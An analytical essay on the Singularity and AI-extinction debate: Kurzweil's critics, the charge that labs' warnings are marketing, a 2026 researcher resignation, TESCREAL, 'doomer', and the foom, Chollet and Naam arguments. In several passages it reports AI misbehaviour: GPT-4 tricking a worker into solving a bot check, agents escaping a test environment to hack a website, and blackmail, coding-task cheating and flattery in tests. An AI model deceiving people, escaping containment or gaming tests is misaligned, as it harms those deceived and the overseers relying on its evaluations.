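In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers responded to a press report that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2020. In a post titled *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called Kurzweil a kook, a "pseudo-scientific dingbat" and "just another Deepak Chopra for the computer science cognoscenti" (Chopra writes about alternative medicine). Gizmodo reprinted the post and said that, personal attacks aside, Myers made some strong points.

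Myers called Kurzweil a dingbat, but his objection to Kurzweil's genome argument, which Horgan also attacked, does not depend on the insult. Kurzweil had reasoned that about half of the compressed genome describes the brain, which comes to 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code. Myers replied that the genome contains only molecular tools, which cells use in response to one another and to their surroundings as the brain develops. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's arithmetic. Biologists could not read RHEB's function off its sequence, so they had to do experiments to find out how it interacts with other proteins.

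*Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes Kurzweil's answer at length. Kurzweil said he had spoken of two decades, not one, and only of understanding the brain's basic principles. He also said he had used the genome to argue that the brain is less complex than people suppose, and never as a method for decoding it. This fits his earlier statement, quoted in *Scientific American*, that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

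Myers wrote "I don't care" about the dates and claimed that he had never made an issue of them. But his first post attributed a ten-year prediction to Kurzweil and answered it with a prediction for 2020. Myers had relied on a news story, and he should have checked what Kurzweil said before accusing him of ignorance.

Myers's better objections still hold after the correction. Kurzweil had not estimated how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they still had to learn or how fast they were learning it, so he could not derive a date from "exponential" progress. Myers pointed out that a penny in a savings account also grows exponentially but won't make anyone a millionaire by retirement. He was less convincing when he compared the genome to a computer chip, whose transistors reveal little about the size of the software that runs on it. A chip's software is installed from outside,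 but a brain doesn't receive a finished program that way. Much of the information a brain has beyond its genome comes from experience, which engineers can give a machine as training data.

He predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and describe all its functions, and he was right. He had also listed protein folding as an unsolved first step, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction that same year. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position between the two men, agreeing with Kurzweil about the broad course of technology but finding that he picked favourable examples.

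That last complaint is personal and relevant, because Kurzweil asks people to trust his dates. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reviewed his record. In 2005, for example, he told an audience that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings, and that images would be "written directly to our retina". Unlike the word "kook", a list of failed predictions like this one gives readers a reason to discount his next date.

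### The charge that warnings are marketing

Several of the companies building advanced AI warn that it could kill everyone. Critics say these warnings work as advertising because they imply that the product is very powerful. Quanta Magazine (2026) called such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". It discussed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's training and failures. The card describes how GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but omits the prompts and interventions from the humans running the exercise. This is a good criticism because readers can check the omission without knowing OpenAI's reason for it.

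A month later the linguist Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, made the charge more generally. She told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thought they drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* also included the companies' reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future.

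In autumn 2026, after the alarm spread to the general public, two critics gave up most of the accusation of dishonesty. The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that technology companies had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else could understand, but he added that they now seem to believe it themselves. An angrier essay in Defector mentioned "cynical marketing reasons" and the pleasure of thinking that one's work decides humanity's fate, but allowed that the people giving the warnings might believe them. If the warnings are sincere, a critic has to show that they are mistaken, which takes evidence about AI. As evidence, Defector offered the statement that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face.

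Ball's better argument is about who counts as an expert. He quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists believe people from the industry and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". His example was a BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton said that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god."

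Bender is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on everything AI might do. People who train models know a lot about what those models can do, but little more than anyone else about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. The presenter should have asked where the 10% came from. But Ball went on to say that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Framing may be why a journalist accepts a number too easily, but it isn't evidence that the number is too high.

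David Krueger, an AI researcher who defends the warnings, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story that they are a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, according to openparliament.ca. I. J. Good raised the possibility of extermination in 1958, so the companies did not invent the fear, though they could still exploit it. Krueger granted that their chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

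Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* pointed out that the heads of the three leading AI companies had warned about extinction, but that the typical chief executive of a large technology company says AI will be overwhelmingly good and its risks are manageable. If such warnings helped sell software, one would expect more chief executives to give them. The argument isn't conclusive, since a young company that needs investors may gain more from dramatic claims than an established one does.

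People who play down AI's risks can have commercial motives too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said in 2023 that fears of extinction distracted people from "real risks with this technology" (Fortune, 2023). Cohere sells AI to businesses, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had invested in it. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of its profits should dismiss Gomez's reassurance for the same reason, or consider the arguments on both sides.

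### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views within two days in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

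He anticipated being accused of marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that executives express fears in private that they tone down in the press. Some of the thread would still have worked as advertising. Fortune (2026) quotes him predicting superhuman systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight".

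Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic with no stock, because he had been there four months and employees' stock starts to vest after six. Strictly, he gave up the prospect of shares, although Forlini wrote that he gave up the shares themselves. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general.

It would have been a strange campaign, though. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI by name. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, responded by calling for a pause in Anthropic's stock-market launch until someone had investigated the claims, and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. But money is not the only possible reward.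 Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out that Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand and was thinking of a career in independent commentary.

Defector's writer admitted that he had not read far enough into the Wall Street Journal's story to find out whether Coxon had given up any money, the fact most relevant to his charge. He also claimed that the alarmists inside the industry overwhelmingly want people to accept AI as inevitable rather than stop or slow it. This doesn't fit Coxon, who wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as NDTV reported.

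The value of Coxon's testimony depends on which of his claims it is meant to support. He is a direct witness on whether AI researchers are afraid, and others have backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and author of the newsletter Interconnects, considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he judged that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's view. This is strong evidence that at least some of the fear is real.

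Coxon's claim that neither company is acting responsibly has much less support. Forlini complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. These criticisms concern his evidence, not his character. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about the later effects of the pressure to race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but never fake.

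His resignation adds very little support to the claim that AI could kill everyone, because people often sacrifice money for false beliefs. Hubinger said he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so the claim depends on the argument for an intelligence explosion and the evidence about AI research. Lambert addressed that argument directly. He thinks proponents greatly underestimate how much human organisations slow down model development, and that systems superhuman at mathematics still lack intuition and creativity.

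Lambert also suggested why insiders believe it. He and his friends outside the two companies find that people there work with "a religious energy", and he thinks that being right about AI so often has made them too sure about what comes next. His explanation is relevant because the public is relying on their judgement, but it is weak evidence, since a record of correct forecasts is normally a reason to take a forecaster more seriously.

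The computer scientist Cal Newport believed the engineers and was furious with them. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guessed that an ideology of technological salvation drives the companies and that their staff see themselves as prophets of a "digital deity". The useful part of his post is his engineering argument that the danger comes from one kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision, and that the companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue. That argument doesn't depend on what anyone at Anthropic believes about salvation. The title is unfair, because warning that you may fail to prevent a disaster is not a threat to cause one.

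Newport and Defector both ask why people who believe the warning keep building AI. The question is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Coxon answers that researchers continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Even if the researchers were hypocrites, the warning could still be true.

### The eugenics charge

A more academic attack concerns where the ideas came from. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the drive to build AGI comes from seven related ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

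Part of the history is well established. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. But using this against the Singularity is a genetic argument, and an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. None of the five premises in Good's argument is about which humans should have children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and nobody rejects those methods because of his views on eugenics.

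The ancestry could matter in a different way, by raising questions about values and trust. If a group asks for the power to decide what humanity should become, people are entitled to ask what it thinks of disabled people, or of those who don't want to merge with machines. The answer has to come from what the group's living members say and do. Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. They wrote that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its makers intend it to do everything and never specify what it is for.

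Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine Asterisk with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), arguing that the acronym lumps together people who have overlapping histories and social circles but disagree about a great deal. This is a serious problem for the charge when it comes to AI, because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want governments to forbid it.

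Some critics have been more careful. An article in New Lines Magazine describes how Yudkowsky deleted a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI because it was giving people nightmares, and wrote a 122-chapter Harry Potter fan fiction. The writer then says none of this is meant to dismiss him.

### Attacks on sceptics

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that neural networks trained on ever more data would stay unreliable, and that AI needed to combine them with older methods that manipulate symbols. The following month, as OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, Altman tweeted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". The tweet plays on a popular joke about the confidence of mediocre white men.

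Altman named nobody, but Marcus took the post as aimed at him and has since cited it as an example of ridicule in place of an answer. He has a point, because although DALL-E 2 was some evidence that deep learning had not hit a wall, good pictures are weak evidence that a system can reason reliably. The word "mediocre" is not evidence for either side. Altman could have compared sceptics' predictions with what happened, which would have been a relevant personal criticism, like IEEE Spectrum's of Kurzweil. Such a comparison would count against some sceptics today, since neural networks have advanced much further since 2022 than talk of a wall suggested.

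Proponents also often explain doubt as fear, a habit older than the word "Singularity" in its present sense. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful and so one should hope they are impossible. Its author, Alan Turing, suspected that this objection was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most, and decided that it called for consolation rather than refutation. Turing was fair, because he also answered eight other objections on their merits. Later enthusiasts have often attributed doubt to fear without answering the doubters' arguments. One pseudonymous author, for example, thought that science-fiction writers felt threatened by reality.

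In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong, without showing that he is. Fear is a particularly poor explanation here because each side uses it against the other. Critics say that people believe in the Singularity because they fear death, while proponents say that people doubt it because they fear being surpassed, and both may be right about many people.

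### The label "doomer"

A doomer is someone who thinks that advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The word is usually hostile, but journalists also use it as shorthand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied it to Coxon's resignation, and Gizmodo called Coxon "Doomlord". Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" because serious leaders in the industry have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

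Others accept the word more readily. Liron Shapira calls his podcast Doom Debates. He told his guest Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the label is workable because most ordinary people agree when he says AI might kill everyone. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira also says that Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues hate the term and consider it a weapon. Stewart doesn't like it either, but thinks fighting it is hopeless.

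During a public quarrel with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in July 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed anger at being called a doomer, according to Fortune (2025). By early 2026 he was criticising "doomerism" himself, which he defined as the belief that doom is inevitable. Stewart, one of the more pessimistic people in the debate, does not fit that definition, and answered that he would relax if he believed doom was inevitable. He puts the chance of catastrophe at about 75%, and most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people will decide not to build superintelligence.

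In his essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", the AI policy writer Dean Ball describes a "tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind", in which superintelligence can do anything because it is superintelligence. The objection is a good one against anyone who reasons this way. But Ball concedes that most people in the field are too smart to say it literally, and because he attributes the reasoning to a type of mind, no particular person has to answer him.

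Bender uses the label more widely. On her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she promised in 2024 to deflate "some doomers", meaning a team at Google DeepMind that had tested the company's Gemini models for dangerous capabilities and reported no evidence of strong ones. In another episode a guest described Sanders's "descent into doomerism". On 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, Bender and her co-host, the sociologist Alex Hanna, explained why they think mockery helps keep the industry's claims in check. But sceptics should want teams to look for danger and to report when they find little, and calling the DeepMind team doomers hides what it found.

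The word "doomer" now covers Stewart at 75%, Shapira at about 50%, Hubinger at somewhat over 10% within a decade, and researchers who only run tests. Their goals differ too. Stewart's institute wants the world to stop building superintelligence, while Hubinger works for a company that is trying to build it. Philip Ball goes further and sees little difference between doomers and boosters, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Their forecasts do share this, but he overlooks that doomers want to ban the technology boosters want to sell.

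Lambert expects the confusion to do harm. He takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously without expecting extinction, and he thinks Coxon's sudden fame has left little room for that position. He worries that people who want faster progress will now dismiss every safety measure as part of the mass delusion of the "doomers".

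## How proponents have answered their critics

Proponents have answered many of their critics' arguments in book chapters, long series of blog posts, replies to single essays and at least one friendly interview. They have also tried to explain why their critics miss the point, sometimes instead of answering the criticism.

### Kurzweil's list of objections

In a long chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil lists thirteen objections from critics, replies briefly to each and then discusses several in detail. Some of the objections have little to do with an intelligence explosion. For example, philosophers of mind care whether a computer can truly understand Chinese, but a machine could design a better machine either way. Two other objections are more serious challenges to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

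One objection is that exponential growth always ends, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil agreed that computing has limits, but he estimated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^42 calculations per second, 10^16 times as many as all living human brains combined. If he is even roughly right, physics won't stop computers from improving any time soon. But we can't tell from a distant limit how fast engineers will approach it. Airliners, for example, are no faster than they were in the 1960s, though they fly far below the speed of light.

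The other criticism is that hardware improves while software stays "stuck in the mud". Kurzweil answered that between 1945 and 1985, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to solve one standard type of equation by a factor of 300,000, a gain of about 38% a year without faster machines. He admitted that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year.

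These figures refute the claim that software doesn't improve, but they don't show how to write a program that thinks. Kurzweil relied on copying the brain for that. He expected detailed models and simulations of its several hundred regions by about 2025, but neuroscientists have not produced them.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the plan in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay for *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by Kurzweil's date of 2045.

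They called their main reason the "complexity brake". They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories have to become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They did not think scanning would solve the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes their example of a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

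Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), first complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book, which Kurzweil had written specifically to answer such criticisms. The complaint was weak because the book's only answer about software was to reverse-engineer the brain, and Allen and Greaves were disputing how soon anyone could do that.

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns merely extends past trends, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of single inventions and the overall cost of computing. The comparison shows that orderly trends can come from disorderly events.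 But nobody has derived Kurzweil's curve from the behaviour of engineers, as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Without such a derivation, we don't know when the trend would fail.

Kurzweil answered Allen's complexity brake with an argument about the size of the genome. Allen had said that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil called this "simply impossible", because it would take hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information and the compressed genome holds only tens of millions. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion connections must come mostly from repetition, including about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex. His figure for the genome has varied, from 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* to between 30 and 100 million in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*,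 but the difference hardly matters here because all these numbers are tiny next to the number of connections.

A small design can still produce unique results, just as a few physical rules produce endlessly different snowflakes. A year earlier, Myers had written that pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex, share a general shape but are each "as unique as a snowflake". He argued that the differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify them. Kurzweil had also written that the brain's wiring involves a great deal of randomness. So Allen could be right that every circuit is unique even if Kurzweil is right about the genome.

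Repetition does help against another version of the objection. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, based on the number of ways to group the parts of a system. Three parts can be grouped in 5 ways, and ten parts in 115,975. For the 2 million neurons that the calculation assigns to the visual cortex, working through the interactions would take about 10 million years, even with computers improving at the pace of Moore's law. But if the brain consists of repeated modules, researchers could study one module closely and then look at how the modules connect, instead of examining every grouping. They still couldn't infer from the size of the genome how long it would take to understand one module.

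Other proponents replied that nobody needs to understand the brain to simulate it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Hanson gave a more careful version in Overcoming Bias' *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. He wrote that to emulate a brain, you need to know how a brain cell turns input signals into output signals, which is much less than knowing how the whole brain thinks. This answers the complexity brake more directly than the genome argument does. It also partly concedes the bird example, since Hanson accepts that you need to know how the parts behave.

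AI has since advanced by a method that neither Kurzweil nor Allen emphasised. Engineers trained networks on vast amounts of text, and the systems learned to write, program and do mathematics without anyone having a theory of human cognition. Allen and Greaves had claimed that such software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which has turned out to be wrong for a wide range of skills. Kurzweil was wrong to treat the brain as the main source of algorithms, although he mentioned in his reply that much of AI had progressed without it. His predicted date for the singularity, 2045, is still untested. Neither he nor Allen had a measure of how far researchers had to go or how fast they were moving, and AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that the lack of one left Allen's argument with too little support to judge.

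### Whether one system pulls ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky had a much longer argument about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". It began in late 2008 as a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists an in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. Their collected edition has more than 700 pages, including guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman and a long summary by Kaj Sotala.

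Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought that at some point a single AI could pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Alexander summarizes this view in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

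They disagreed about whether one system would pull ahead or many would advance together. The answer depends partly on the speed of growth, because an explosion can turn a small head start into an overwhelming lead. Suppose two projects follow the k = 2 curve given earlier, A = 1/(1 − t), with one 0.05 units of time behind the other. The leader is 10% more capable at time 0.5, twice as capable at 0.95 and six times as capable at 0.99. If growth is exponential instead, with k = 1, the leader is always about 5% more capable.

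The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, and Hanson argued mainly against that assumption. Companies copy one another's products, hire one another's staff and sell one another their improvements. He thought intelligence would come from many modest tools and pieces of knowledge, so any one project would have to get most of them from elsewhere. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work, and he thought an AI's changes to its own design might be hard for others to use.

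In one respect, Hanson's view has since held up better than Yudkowsky's. Progress has come from very large companies with enormous amounts of data and hardware, and no small project has overtaken the world with a self-rewriting program. But Yudkowsky was surprised by deep learning, which he later wrote had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than even he had argued to Hanson.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report is relevant to both positions. If the details would help competitors, competitors can copy the improvements once they learn of them, as Hanson would expect. But a company can also keep the details secret for a while, and in an intelligence explosion even brief secrecy could matter a great deal.

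### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Yudkowsky answered it about a week later. He credited Chollet with keeping mostly to object-level arguments, and set out only to examine whether those arguments worked, not to make the entire case for an intelligence explosion.

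Chollet argued first that general intelligence does not exist, because a mind is always adapted to particular problems. He cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that this average covers every conceivable universe, and that nearly all of these are random noise. Our universe has patterns, and human brains work on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because the same physical regularities hold there. This refutes the objection based on the theorems, but it does not show how much more general than a human a machine could become.

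Chollet next argued that circumstances limit people more than their brains do. He said that most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary, and that a gifted child who grew up without human culture would never become a scientist. On this view, most human intelligence is in our books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees rather than with each other. Both species live on the same planet, but only humans, who have better brains, built a civilisation.

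Both could be right, since brains built the culture that brains now depend on. But Chollet's isolated child is a poor model for an AI, which can start with much of what humanity has written and may sometimes not even need that. Weeks before the essay came out, DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and none of the knowledge that human players had built up over centuries. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go suits this method unusually well, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and instantly. An AI doing research that needs real experiments would still have to wait for the results.

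Chollet also pointed out that no human brain has ever designed a greater intelligence by itself. But a company can run many copies of an AI and have them share what they learn, so one person working alone is the wrong comparison.

His last argument was about how self-improving systems behave in practice. Science uses its own discoveries to make further ones, yet he thought its progress had been roughly linear while its resources grew exponentially, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancelled the feedback. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy also feeds on its own output and has grown exponentially. He also repeated his point that human brains have stayed the same, so the history of science can't show what happens when researchers get smarter.

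World output is a good counterexample to the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth. But it isn't an example of a runaway, and it doesn't resolve Chollet's worry about diminishing returns. Garicano and Imas found the same pattern in AI research itself. Yudkowsky's point about unchanged brains explains why past growth might stop being a guide to future growth, but he couldn't show that it would.

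### Dvorsky's interview with Naam

In 2014 George Dvorsky, a futurist who wrote for the website io9, read a *Popular Science* article that dismissed the Singularity as a faith-based initiative and described Naam as a "Singularity skeptic". Dvorsky contacted Naam and began by asking what he meant by "Singularity". Their conversation became *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

Naam "100%" believed that machines smarter than humans were possible in principle, but he thought they were much further away than enthusiasts supposed. He also objected to the name "singularity". He said that a singularity in mathematics involves infinity, and that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let you make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to a level that is "pretty damned high in fairly short order". He agreed that the word had lost its meaning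 and suggested retiring it, and said he was "still on the fence" about a fast takeoff, the claim Naam most wanted to dispute.

Naam argued against a fast takeoff on the grounds that many interesting problems are extremely hard for computers. Exponentially more computing power may bring only roughly linear progress on the problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. Dvorsky suggested that running many processors in parallel could make up for this, but it couldn't. If a problem becomes twice as hard with each added item, a thousand times as many processors let you handle only about ten more items. A better reply would have been that these results are about perfect solutions in the worst case. A delivery company, for example, can use a good route without proving that it is the shortest.

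Naam quantified the difficulty in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the essay behind the interview. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself. This assumes the AI has enough time for two units of work, which would produce a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, compared with the AI's own 2.

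With more time, the AI can do better. Suppose the work a designer does each year is proportional to its intelligence. A team at level 1 needs 4 years to build an AI at level 2. That AI needs 8 years to build one at level 4, which needs 16 years to build one at level 8. Capability and the time needed both double with each generation, so capability grows linearly, as in the earlier case. Naam's assumption therefore rules out a runaway, but machines can still improve until they are far beyond us.

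The two men ended by discussing hacked devices, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism, and they agreed about most of it. Naam remarked on how far the discussion had drifted. Dvorsky had contributed to this by shifting early on from a single superintelligence to a swarm of narrow expert systems, which could do great harm without an intelligence explosion. Their politeness made each man's views easy to identify, but it also meant that neither pressed the other on fast takeoff, which Naam was still disputing in 2026.

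### Linear thinking and absurdity

Proponents have often attributed disbelief to a flaw in critics' thinking. Kurzweil argues that critics expect change to continue at its recent pace. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that most forecasts ignore the "historical exponential view" and so underestimate long-term change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), by a critic, quotes a later version of this argument in which he blames "unexamined intuition".

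Some people do make this mistake. Suppose someone says that AI can't reach a certain level within ten years because it covered only a fiftieth of the distance last year. She is assuming that the yearly gain will stay the same. If the gain doubles every year instead, AI will reach that level during the sixth year, counting last year as the first, because the first five years' gains add up to 62% of the distance and the sixth adds another 64%. Pointing this out corrects her calculation, but Kurzweil still has to show that the gain will double every year.

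Many critics accept that some trends are exponential but doubt that this one will continue. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware had improved exponentially but disputed that software had. Naam told Dvorsky that he was counting on exponential progress in solar power to deal with climate change. Calling these critics linear thinkers misrepresents their view and leaves their reasons unanswered. Even the fairly sympathetic *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* said that Kurzweil seemed to pick the trends that suited him.

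Proponents also accuse critics of treating an idea's seeming absurdity as disproof. Yudkowsky calls this absurdity bias, and Kurzweil discussed "incredulity" separately in his chapter on critics. His example was Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who called it "silly" to imagine tiny robots working in the bloodstream. Kurzweil thought resistance to intelligent machines resembled resistance to Copernicus and Darwin, who had also made humans seem less special.

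The charge fits Defector's remark that autocorrect won't exterminate humanity, which offers no argument except that the idea sounds silly. It fits Smalley less well, because he had also given chemical reasons why machines could not place atoms one at a time. Those reasons needed a chemical answer, which Kurzweil attempted elsewhere in the book. Still, most claims that sound absurd are false, so a feeling of absurdity is a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing else about the subject. It should carry very little weight once that person has examined the argument.

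Like a charge about motives, a diagnosis of why a critic is wrong matters only if readers have been relying on his judgement. Proponents also need to show that his judgement errs in a consistent direction. If nine out of ten of a sceptic's published forecasts have been too slow, the next one will probably be too slow. Without such a record, the diagnosis doesn't show that the critic is wrong. Errors don't all go one way, since Greenblatt's estimate of the 2026 speed-up was too low and some of Kurzweil's dates have been too early.

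### The dispute over unfalsifiable stories

By 2025 the most prominent statement of the fearful view was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argued that current training methods give AIs goals unlike ours, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book for relying on parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and wrote that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

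Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had offered six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AIs as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues replied that all six are recognisably human. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AIs as weak evidence because companies train the systems to seem friendly. They argued that one could say the same of a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everybody.

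The cookie example leaves out the reason we trust the colleague. We have long experience of people, and very few of them poison their workmates. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs powerful enough to get away with it. Human drives might not be reassuring either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was reposted, said that one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous.

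Barnett and colleagues' central complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares shift their arguments. They wrote that the two had not predicted today's language models and that, whenever new evidence seemed to go against them, they said their theory had always allowed for it. But the essay also claims that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill people, which we rarely if ever see. A theory can't both fit every possible observation and conflict with this one. The complaint makes more sense as an accusation that the theory failed on its plain reading and that its supporters then reinterpreted it. Proving that would require comparing earlier and later statements to show the change, which the essay doesn't do.

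One commenter called the demand for empirical evidence "logical rudeness", a term for ways of arguing that never let the other side's points count. Yudkowsky had used the term years earlier. A standard example is dropping a refuted argument for another without admitting the loss, which is close to what the essay accuses him of. Another commenter argued that evidence might be missing even if the theory is true, because a weak system may be unable to deceive its trainers. We therefore learn little about strong systems when we find no deception in weak ones. This is a sound reason not to be reassured by negative test results, but it doesn't show that we should expect the danger.

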